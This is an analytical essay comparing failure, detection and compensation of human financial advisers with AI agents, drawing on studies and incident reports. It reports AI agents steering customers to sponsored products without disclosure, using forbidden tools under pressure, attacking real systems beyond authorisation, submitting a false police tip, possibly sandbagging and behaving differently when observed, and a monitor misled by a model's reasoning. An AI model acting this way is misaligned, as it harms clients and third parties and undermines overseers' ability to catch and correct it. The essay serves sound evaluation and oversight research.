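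To turn these results into an error rate, a tester has to pick a threshold. If a change in the advice of 20 points or more counts as a failure, the models failed between 23% and 35% of households. That overstates the error rate, because some of those households had changed their minds, and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. A second test used answers that 171 people in Germany and Switzerland gave six months apart, with no crisis in between, and the advice changed about as much. Bakshi and colleagues did not measure whether any client would have lost money.

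When the model asked a single scripted question to check the answer and the client corrected it, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable worked less well. It reduced the swing in some models but raised the stock share for clients who wanted no risk from 4% to 22%, which could be a worse error for those clients than the original one.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how much of a client's situation AI investment advice takes into account. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied independently, and asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios and measured how much the predictions relied on each fact about the client. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance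 accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income hardly mattered. For the largest model, GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more evenly.

The summary measure squares each fact's share of the weight and adds up the squares, so a score of 1 means that a single fact decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, which is about the score it would get if one fact carried 88% of the weight and another carried 12% (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79). Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

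A crude rule can still produce a portfolio that suits a particular client, and a regulator reading her file would judge the portfolio. Ross and Lo therefore go a little too far in arguing that advice based on only one fact cannot meet the legal standard of suitability. Their score measures how a model decides and cannot be converted into a share of clients who received unsuitable advice.

Human advisers seem to have nearly the opposite fault. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which one language model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice did. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Canadian evidence that an adviser's own preferences explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. A test that changed only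 the client's stated risk tolerance would make such an adviser look consistent. A fair test would also change other facts that ought to matter, such as a client's plan to retire next year, and count it as a failure if the advice stayed the same.

### When somebody pays for the recommendation

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of betrayal rates. It tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking website. The instructions encouraged, but did not order, each model to favour certain airlines that paid the website a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's preference for a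 particular airline would not affect the result.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of customers who seemed poor. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model still brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it left out the price or the sponsorship.

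| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out a price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

The last two columns cover only the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative. A model's rank depends heavily on the definition of betrayal. Claude 4.5 Opus has the lowest rate in the table if betrayal means recommending the worse deal, and the highest if it means not disclosing who is paying. Both would matter under a fiduciary standard. None of the models made a false statement about a flight, so a test for lies alone would have found no betrayal.

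The size of the commission had a less consistent effect than the customer's wealth. Human agents presumably respond to how much they could earn, but these models seemed to respond mainly to the instruction. Telling them to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but it often had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials.

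*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected to the study, arguing that the cheapest flight is not always the best one, that a wealthy customer might happily pay more for a better airline, and that the models had only followed their instructions. The study chose the sponsors at random, which answers the point about better airlines. But the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model that assumes rich customers like expensive things would also have recommended it. Repeating the test with no sponsor would show how much this assumption affected the results.

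The point about instructions is partly right. These rates are for a model together with a set of instructions, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude steers its ordinary users. But that doesn't mean nobody was betrayed. If a brokerage tells its staff to push an expensive fund and they obey, their clients still pay for it. Testers of a delegated AI agent should use the exact instructions that the company will give the agent in service, and attribute the resulting betrayals to the product as a whole.

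A company's interests can also influence an automated system's behavior when no instruction mentions them. Feng and colleagues list examples from automated investment services, such as filling portfolios with the owner's own funds, earning money from where trades are sent, and sharing revenue with affiliates. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when AI coding agents were free to choose a software kit for adding an AI model to a program, Anthropic's Claude picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not.

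These choices earn money for the agent's maker, but the reason may simply be that each agent's training covered its maker's product best. The choices resemble those of the Canadian advisers who believed in the expensive funds they sold, and they belong with the borderline cases.

### How fragile the measured rates are

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiments on 12 models, ten of which were not in the original study. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The other two were older OpenAI models that both teams had tested. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended it in 45% of trials, compared with a rate of about 71% that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original results. They think OpenAI probably changed the model while keeping its name. An AI model's measured failure rate may be out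 of date after the next update, unlike a human adviser's record, which can stay attached to him for decades.

Small scoring decisions had even larger effects. Both teams used a second AI model to score whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, some of these judging models used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned a blank verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7% when the team had expected about 65%. In another early run, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and the judge wrongly scored the customer as having been told about the sponsorship. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was therefore 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Anyone who relies on a published failure rate should ask for a sample of the replies with their scores.

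The customer's behaviour also affected the rate. When the customer first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, the average for the ten newer models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A tester who simulates only careful shoppers would therefore approve an agent that exploits careless ones. The request would not help with every product. In a separate experiment with no such table, the models promoted payday lenders, who offer short-term loans at very high interest, to a customer in financial trouble in about 96% of trials, and the two older OpenAI models did so in every trial.

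*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) collected 117 shopping questions written by users and put them to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It tested both the public versions and the APIs, which most audits use. Testing an agent in the form customers use is closer to sending a test client into an adviser's office than testing it through an API.

### Breaking the rules under pressure

In some tests, a model can't complete its task without breaking the rules. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Each job came with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions explained the harm that the forbidden tool would do, but the safe tool always returned an error, so a model could finish the job only by using the forbidden one. Up to 12 messages then raised the pressure, for example with a closer deadline, a threatened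 budget or an order from a more senior manager.

Without pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios. By the end of the pressure messages, the average had risen to 46.9%. Part of the increase may come from extra opportunities, because a model had at most 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 over the whole test. The increase also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same rates without pressure, 3.6% and 3.7%, but finished at 12.2% and 77.8%, a difference that testing only without pressure would have missed.

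These failures are hard to classify as either error or betrayal. When asked, the models almost always answered that using the forbidden tool was against the rules, so ignorance does not explain the failures. But a model that breaks a rule to finish its principal's task gains nothing obvious at her expense. The nearest human equivalent is the unauthorised activity on American advisers' records, which is also hard to classify. For an agent that manages money, it would be sensible to count breaches of authority separately.

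This behaviour has also occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. An AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These actions occurred in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which used several models.

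That is 8% of runs across several models, so the rate for Mythos 5 alone may be much higher. The figure also can't be used as a general failure rate for AI agents, because AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it warns that the combination of conditions did not match public use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. A count of failures across all of them would better show how unusual the July runs were, though it would still measure behaviour in tests rather than in use by customers.

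Developers have used incidents like this to design new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models a very difficult or impossible task to see whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

### From a provoking test to a yearly rate

None of these percentages can be set beside the 0.60% of American advisers who receive a misconduct entry each year. A provoking test measures how often an agent fails once it is in a tempting or difficult situation. The yearly rate also depends on how often such situations arise:

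failures per decision = share of decisions with the temptation × failure rate when tempted

Suppose an agent recommends an overpriced sponsored product in 40% of the trials that give it the chance, and that it makes 20 decisions a year for each client. If the chance arises in one decision out of 200, the agent betrays the client in 0.2% of decisions, and about 3.9% of clients suffer at least one betrayal a year. If the chance arises in one decision out of 10,000, only about 0.08% of clients do. The same test result is therefore compatible with a yearly rate far above or far below 0.60%.

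The 0.60% also counts advisers, not clients, and leaves out undiscovered failures, whereas a tester sees every failure in the test.

An AI agent's failure rate on a test designed to provoke misconduct is better compared with a rate from an audit study, which tests human advisers in a similar way. Ideally, both would involve the same product and the same temptation. In Anagol and colleagues' audit, for example, Indian insurance agents recommended the worse policy 60% to 90% of the time. Those figures are as alarming as most of the results for AI models, but few people would say that 60% to 90% of everything an insurance agent does is misconduct.

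To estimate a yearly rate for an AI agent, its operator would need to record:

- how many clients the agent served over a full year, and how many decisions it made for each;
- how often a decision involved a product, trade or buyer that paid the operator or its partners;
- which version of the model and which instructions were in force at the time;
- the failures that independent reviewers found in a random sample of decisions, whether or not a client had complained.

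*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and that ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions. These figures give a rough idea of how often a commercial interest is present, but not of how often it changes the answer, since an ad can appear beside an honest recommendation.

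Tests designed to provoke failures are still worth running because serious betrayal may be so rare in ordinary use that even a large sample contains no cases. A client would also like to know how her agent behaves when its maker is short of money. Such tests are better than ordinary data for discovering what kinds of failure an agent is capable of, although ordinary data give a better estimate of the failure rate.

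### When the agent suspects a test

AI models often suspect that they are being tested, and some mention it in their written reasoning. A model that behaves better when it expects scrutiny will have a lower failure rate in the test than in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this doubt about the evidence for GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour and adds that the model may be faking. Suspicion could also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game might do things to an imaginary client that it would not do to a real one.

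People react to scrutiny too. An adviser who knew that a test client was coming would probably behave better and prepare his paperwork, which is why Mullainathan and colleagues sent their auditors undercover. File reviews avoid most of this problem because the adviser finished the work before he knew that anyone would check that particular file. Testers can apply both methods to an AI agent by hiding test clients among its real ones and by reviewing a random sample of its past decisions. They can also report the failure rate separately for trials in which the model's output mentioned a possible test, although the model may have detected the test in other trials without mentioning it.

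Deliberately poor work is harder to catch than a bad recommendation. An estate agent who makes fewer calls for a client than he would for himself leaves no document that proves it. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that the model is doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like.

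Levitt and Syverson compared sales of real estate agents' own homes with sales of their clients' homes. A similar comparison could help detect whether an AI agent is holding back effort. A tester can give the agent pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in whether it has a reason to hold back. For instance, both tasks might be home sales with a quick low offer, but only in the first will the buyer take out a mortgage with the agent's maker. If the agent works less hard to find other bidders in the first sale, the difference shows up across many pairs even if no single sale looks suspicious.

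### Putting people through the same scenarios

Most tests of AI models have no human control group, so a failure rate of 30% could be much better or much worse than a person's. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an exception, in which human participants and delegated AI agents made the same decisions with help from a system that looked up documents for them. In some runs, the researchers planted misleading documents and told the system to slant what it found. This reduced the humans' accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and the AI agents' by up to 28.

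The AI agents' smaller drop in accuracy counts in their favour, but it doesn't show that they fail less often. If people went from 90% accuracy to 40% and the agents from 65% to 37%, the agents would have lost less but still ended up slightly less accurate. The decisions were also artificial, with a known right answer. Licensed advisers working in their own field might do better than the participants.

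A control group for financial advice would need actual advisers, given the same facts about the same clients as the AI agent. Ross and Lo made their models answer in a fixed form, with a list of products, a percentage for each and a short reason. If the advisers used the same form, reviewers would find it harder to tell which answers came from software. The researchers would also have to choose advisers at random or send them undercover test clients, because advisers who volunteer for a study of misconduct are unlikely to be typical.

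Matching the incentives is the hardest part. A human adviser earns money from a commission, while an AI model receives no money and learns about the commission from its instructions. The most useful comparison is probably between an adviser on his normal pay and an AI agent under the instructions its firm would normally give it. This would show which of the two serves a client better under the arrangements companies actually make, which is what a client choosing between them needs to know. It would not show whether people or machines are more honest by nature.

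Experiments that ask human and AI agents to cheat on somebody's behalf measure how often agents obey a dishonest principal, which is different from how often they betray an honest one. If a client tells her agent to overstate her income on a mortgage application and the agent does it, the agent has deceived the lender but obeyed the client. A high rate of compliance is a good reason to worry about what dishonest clients could do with AI agents, but it cannot be used as a rate of betrayal. An agent that refuses every such request may still steer its own client into an expensive fund.

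## Comparing how failures are found, punished and compensated

Suppose an adviser puts the 60-year-old woman's $400,000 into a fund that charges 1.2% a year because the fund pays him, although one that charges 0.2% would suit her just as well. She loses $4,000 a year without knowing it. Her total loss depends on how soon somebody notices, whether anything stops him from doing it again, and who pays her back. The same is true if an AI agent chooses the fund.

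### How long misconduct stays hidden

*Hiding in Good Times, Caught in Bad* (Honda, 2025) used about 55,700 BrokerCheck records to measure the time between the start of an adviser's misconduct and its formal report. The average was 28.5 months, not counting misconduct that nobody reported. At $4,000 a year, the woman would lose $9,500 in that time. The slowest cases took more than eight years, in which she would lose over $32,000.

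Obvious misconduct came to light sooner. The delay was 35.7% shorter for open unauthorised activity, such as a trade the client never approved, and 58.6% longer for sophisticated fraud. Applied to the average delay, those percentages give roughly 18 and 45 months. In disputes about insurance products, the delay was 61.9% longer among the cases discovered fastest and 90% longer among the slowest.

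An adviser's experience mattered more than twice as much in the slowest cases as in the fastest. Honda calls this "strategic masking", meaning that skilled advisers hide their misconduct. That is plausible, but clients may also check less carefully on someone they have trusted for 15 years. With some products, such as insurance policies, a customer may also learn the real charges only when she tries to withdraw her money, even if the adviser did nothing to conceal them after the sale.

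Clients discovered misconduct faster when markets were turbulent. A doubling of the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, shortened the delay before discovery by 21.1% in the fastest cases but only 7.9% in the most deeply hidden ones. An earlier version of the study, Honda's *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame* (2025), suggests that clients who lose a lot of money are quick to blame their advisers, which fits the jump in recorded misconduct in 2008 and 2009. Records from a long calm market therefore make both human and AI agents look better behaved than they are.

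These delays can make a new AI agent look much safer than it is. The complaints that human advisers receive in any year include many about things they did several years earlier, whereas an AI agent in its first year has no earlier years. Suppose that failures happen evenly throughout that year and that each has the same chance of discovery every month, with an average delay of 28.5 months. Of the failures that will ever come to light, the share discovered by the end of the year is:

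1 − (28.5 / 12) × (1 − e^(−12/28.5)) = 18%

An AI agent that failed exactly as often as human advisers would therefore receive less than a fifth as many complaints in its first year. Real delays don't follow this simple pattern, but first-year complaints would still understate the AI agent's failure rate relative to the advisers'. If the operator replaces the model every year, many of the complaints will arrive when the model responsible is no longer in use.

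### What logs and re-runs can reveal

Records, as well as complaints, can reveal an AI agent's failures. Its operator can store every instruction it received, every document it read and every trade it made. A human adviser leaves emails and file notes, which the Australian file reviews showed can be very sparse.

Investigators can also restart a model at a chosen point in its work and change one fact. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were attempting hacking exercises whose goal was to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

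The re-runs showed differences that the original logs could not:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself during the real incident, but in most of the re-runs it carried on. Its good behaviour may have been luck.

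An investigator could re-run the AI agent's decision about the woman's retirement account without the operator's commission to see whether the result changes, as testers do with invented scenarios. This isn't possible with a human adviser, who can't repeat a past decision with one fact changed. The re-run works only if the operator has kept the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same market data.

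Logs are weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did. Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning, which seemed biased towards conclusions that let the models continue. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A regulator who wants to distinguish error from betrayal should therefore give more weight to how an agent's choices change with its incentives than to how it explains them.

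### Records that nobody has read

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled in and submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

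ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to warn the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that officers then found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

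The tip did little damage, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes all the cases it disclosed, including this one, as having minimal real-world impact. The model's instructions had forbidden purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. On that account, the failure is closer to error than to betrayal, although the police still received a false statement. Anthropic has an interest in this milder interpretation, and it said its view might change with further analysis.

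Seventy-two days is much shorter than Honda's average of 28.5 months, but one disclosed case cannot establish an average, and another took longer. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of a model's work) and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic identified the missing set only in August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator.

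Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute, nonstop, would need more than 17 years to get through the 9.2 million, so software has to do most of the reviewing.

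Software reviewers can also miss failures. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that one kind that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as hurting nobody. An operator that uses one model to check another should plant known failures in the records and count how many the checker finds.

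### Unauthorised acts and slanted advice

Unauthorised acts are the easiest failures to find in logs. If the woman has told her agent to keep no more than 60% of her money in shares, a simple program can check every trade against that limit on the day the agent makes it. Bot Mutiny describes another case, from Anthropic's report, in which Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database "without paying the fee". Anyone who looked at that request could see that the model had bypassed a restriction.

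Slightly slanted advice is much harder to find, because each recommendation may look reasonable. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) measured such a slant by asking AI models to recommend financial advisory firms and checking the firms' disciplinary disclosures to the SEC. Without web search, 39.4% of the firms that two open-weight models (models anyone can download) named had at least one disclosure, compared with 5.1% of all registered firms.

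Part of that gap arises because the models favoured large firms, which have more disclosures. For firms of the same size, the expected share was 14.8%, still far below 39.4%. A client who received one of these recommendations would have seen the name of a big, familiar firm. Nobody had paid for the recommendations, so the pattern was an error, and only a comparison across many answers revealed it.

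The number of answers needed is easy to estimate. Suppose an honest agent would recommend its operator's own fund to 20% of clients and a biased one recommends it to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer needs about 530 recommendations:

(1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75))² / 0.05² ≈ 530

A human adviser who makes one such recommendation a year to each of 80 clients would take more than six years to make that many. At the same rate per client, an AI agent with 8,000 clients would take less than a month. Slanted advice is therefore hard to find in any one log, whether a human or an AI gave it, but easier to find across an AI agent's logs than across one human adviser's work.

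The calculation assumes that the reviewer has access to the logs and knows the honest figure of 20%, which might come from rerunning the agent without the commercial incentive. A client sees only her own account, and an operator that profits from the slant has little reason to look for it.

### What happens to advisers after misconduct

Once somebody discovers the expensive fund, the adviser may lose his job. Egan and colleagues found that almost half of the advisers who engaged in misconduct in a given year had left their firm by the next year, compared with 19% of advisers without recent misconduct. Firms were more likely to part with advisers whose misconduct had cost more.

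Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found new work in the industry within a year. So out of every 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs, 22 moved to another firm within a year, and 28 were out of the industry for at least a year. The new firms tended to pay less and to employ more people with misconduct records. They were also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct.

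The job-loss figure partly reflects the definition of misconduct. One of the six categories that Egan and colleagues counted is leaving a job after allegations, and about 30% of advisers with new misconduct in a year had an entry of that kind. If all of them count as having lost their jobs, the rate among the other 70% is only about 29%:

(50% − 30%) / 70% = 29%

That is still above the normal 19%, but it is a much weaker punishment than "half lose their jobs" suggests. The estimate is rough because some advisers had entries in more than one category. An adviser may still work at the firm after a client's complaint ends in a settlement.

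Honest colleagues can also discipline a firm by leaving it. Gelman and Shoham (2026), in *Misconduct and market implications*, found that advisers with clean records were more likely to leave firms where misconduct had risen, and that they moved to firms that tolerated less of it. Working beside offenders damaged their own reputations. When they leave, a bad firm loses some of its best staff, and clients who notice may take it as a warning. The clients who stay are left with a worse group of advisers.

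### Brokers who keep their insurance licences

An adviser who disappears from BrokerCheck may still be selling investments. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, matched FINRA's records with those of the SEC and state insurance regulators. They describe a broker whom FINRA barred in 2008 after alleging that he had lost clients' money and sent them false account statements. A second federal regulator fined him $150,000 and effectively barred him from commodities trading. In 2022, he still held five types of insurance licence in Florida, where he could sell products such as variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments.

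In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to push brokers with substantial records of misconduct out of the business. Firms would need its approval before hiring such a broker, and some firms with many of them would have to set money aside for customers with claims. Thousands of high-risk brokers left FINRA's system after the proposals. Honigsberg and colleagues found that 98% of them were still registered to sell insurance.

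The increase in departures came almost entirely from brokers who already had insurance licences, so most of them probably kept that licence and did not need to find a new trade. Of the former brokers who stayed in insurance, 92% were licensed to sell annuities and fewer than 15% to sell products such as home insurance. This suggests that they do similar work to before, although having a licence doesn't prove that someone uses it.

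Misconduct is also harder to find and punish in insurance. Agents usually owe customers a lower standard of conduct, and there is no national website like BrokerCheck where customers can look them up. Depending on the state, regulators take action against between one in 1,000 and one in 100 agents each year. Honda also found that insurance disputes take much longer to surface, so the rules probably moved some of the riskiest brokers to the part of the market where clients are slowest to notice a problem.

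Gaps in misconduct records also affect the human base rate. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked the states for data on insurance agents' misconduct, most refused, often because the information was confidential or nobody tracked it. FINRA requires former brokers to report new offences for two years after they leave, but later offences may never reach its register. The recorded misconduct rate could therefore fall without clients being any safer.

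### Whether punishment works on an AI agent

Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to dismissing an adviser. It works better in one respect, because an operator can stop every copy it runs on the same day, whereas a dismissed adviser may find work at a less careful firm. But if the developer sells the model to several companies, the others may go on using it. A company could also present nearly the same model under a new name, so a register of AI agents would have to record which underlying model each product uses and keep that record when the product's name changes.

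Retraining, which has no close human equivalent, can change what a model does in a situation without the threat of punishment. Anthropic rebuilt the incident with Mythos 5 as a simulation, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but nobody would rehire a human adviser whose rate of theft in tempting situations had fallen to 30%. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not show how they would act in a real one.

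Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training for the biased reasoning behind the incident. It thinks newer training exercises explain the improvement, and it has some evidence that adding more of them helps. Without a known cause, an operator cannot be sure that a repair will hold in situations it has not tested. The blocking tools that Anthropic announced in its October report stopped every case in the report when the company tested them, but a different kind of failure might still get through.

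Unlike repair, deterrence can prevent harm. A human adviser may avoid recommending an expensive fund because he fears losing his licence. FINRA's proposals changed brokers' behaviour before the rules took effect, although many of the brokers responded by moving to the insurance industry.

There is no good evidence that the prospect of a penalty deters an AI model in the same way. A model has no salary or licence to lose. Some models do behave differently when they suspect a test, and Mythos 5 was less frank when it expected an outsider to read its answers. The chance of being observed can therefore affect what a model does, but it could lead the model to hide a failure as easily as to avoid one. Those who set a tolerable rate should not assume that threats will make the agent more careful.

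Penalties can still deter the company that operates the agent, which is a reason to place liability there. To remove the profit from a betrayal, a penalty has to satisfy:

penalty × chance of discovery ≥ gain from the betrayal

If the operator gains $4,000 by steering the woman into the expensive fund and regulators discover a third of such cases, the penalty must be at least $12,000 to remove the expected profit. Returning only the $4,000 whenever someone notices would leave the practice profitable. If independent reviewers could examine the logs and find nine cases out of ten, a penalty of about $4,450 would be enough. Operators should therefore not be the only ones with access to the logs.

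This kind of deterrence works against betrayal that profits the operator but does less to prevent errors that earn the operator nothing. Even so, liability for the losses gives the operator a reason to spend more on testing.

### One repair for every copy, and one bad update

Correcting an AI agent corrects every copy of it, but when a firm corrects one human adviser's mistake, its other advisers may keep making it. In the study of recommended advisory firms, giving the models web search brought the share of recommended firms with disciplinary disclosures below the market average. Retraining 100 human advisers to check disciplinary records would take longer, and some would still forget to check.

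The same feature makes a bad update dangerous. Correlated failure happens when many agents fail at once from a shared cause, such as a common model. Suppose each of the 100 advisers in the invented firm has 80 clients and an independent 1% chance per year of making a mistake that harms all of them. On average, 80 of the firm's 8,000 clients are harmed each year. If one AI agent replaces the advisers and has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that harms every client, the average is still 80 a year, but in most years nobody is harmed, and in about one year out of 100 all 8,000 are.

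A regulator could learn very little about the risk from years without harm. An AI agent of this kind has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without harming anyone (0.99^10), while the human firm would almost certainly have had several bad cases by then. A regulator who looked only at these records would prefer the AI agent, although both expose clients to the same average harm.

Operators can limit the damage by giving an update to a small group of clients first and keeping the old version ready. If the new version reaches only 2% of clients in its first month, a mistake that is found within that month harms 160 people instead of 8,000. This protects clients well against unauthorised trades and obvious errors, but much less against bad advice that takes years to detect.

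### What clients of human advisers recover

When a customer dispute on BrokerCheck ended in a payment, the median was $40,000 and the mean was about $550,000, according to Egan and colleagues. A few very large settlements pull the mean up to almost 14 times the median, so the median is a much better guide to what a typical successful client receives. Neither figure measures the share of the loss that the client recovered, since $40,000 would cover most of a $45,000 loss but only a fifth of a $200,000 loss.

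These settlements cost the industry a total of almost half a billion dollars a year. The advisers helped to manage over $30 trillion, so this comes to about $1.67 a year for every $100,000, or less than $7 on the woman's account. If one dollar in 600 were in a fund that needlessly charged an extra 1%, clients would lose as much each year as the industry paid in settlements. Human misconduct is therefore probably compensated much less well than the average settlement suggests, because most clients who pay too much never make a claim.

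A client's chances of compensation also depend on which licence her adviser used. FINRA runs an arbitration system in which customers can bring claims against brokers far more cheaply than in court. People filed 2,893 requests for arbitration in 2021, and 4,029 cases closed that year. The SEC has no equivalent system for clients of investment advisers. Buyers of insurance products are in an even weaker position because, according to Honigsberg and colleagues, they usually can't successfully sue an insurance company over what an agent did. Many clients don't know which kind of adviser they have, and the same person may hold all three licences.

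A client who wins a claim may recover little if the firm cannot pay. FINRA's newer rules partly address this by requiring some firms with many past offenders to keep money in reserve. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme and Australia's Compensation Scheme of Last Resort pay some clients of failed firms, up to a fixed limit. In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and securities that go missing when a brokerage collapses, but does not cover losses from bad advice. A human failure rate that is tolerable where a strong scheme compensates clients may not be tolerable where clients bear the loss themselves.

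### Who pays when the agent is software

Riedl and Desai imagine a human agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight but spends $150. Under agency law, he owes the principal the $50 difference if the extra spending was beyond his authority. An AI agent has no money, so either the principal absorbs the $50 or a company pays it.

The principal could also have trouble cancelling the purchase. An agent has authority to do whatever it reasonably understands the task to require, and nobody can write down every limit in advance. A seller who reasonably believed that the agent had permission may be entitled to keep the money. Riedl and Desai also want AI agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the other side knows who is responsible if something goes wrong. If an agent bids for a house without disclosing this, the seller might not know whether to pursue the buyer, the operator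 or the developer.

Courts can hold a company responsible for its software. Riedl and Desai mention a chatbot that offered a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate him. The woman with the retirement account is in a different position, because the agent that harmed her was supposed to be acting for her, whereas the chatbot was acting for the airline.

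Her claim will depend heavily on who operates the agent. If the operator is a registered investment adviser, it owes her a fiduciary duty. If she has connected a general AI assistant to her brokerage account, she may have only a software contract. Such contracts often cap the provider's liability, for example at the past year's fees. At $20 a month, that cap would be $240, against a loss of $40,000.

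An operator that accepts liability must also be able to pay. At the invented firm, a typical bad year with human advisers harms 80 clients. If each is owed $40,000, the firm needs $3.2 million, which it or its insurer could perhaps pay. A bad update to the AI agent that harms all 8,000 clients would cost $320 million, so the firm would be least able to compensate clients when the most clients needed it. The operator's insurance policy might exclude losses caused by AI, or have a limit based on the losses one careless employee could cause. Anyone judging an AI agent should ask to see the policy and compare its limit with the cost of a failure that affects every client.

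Insurers and companies that sell guarantees for AI agents could help to fill this gap, and an insurer that expects to pay for failures has good reason to examine the agent first. These firms also profit when people believe the risk is large but insurable. A guarantee's value depends on the money behind it and the losses it covers. For example, it might cover an unauthorised purchase, which is easy to prove, but not losses from slanted advice.

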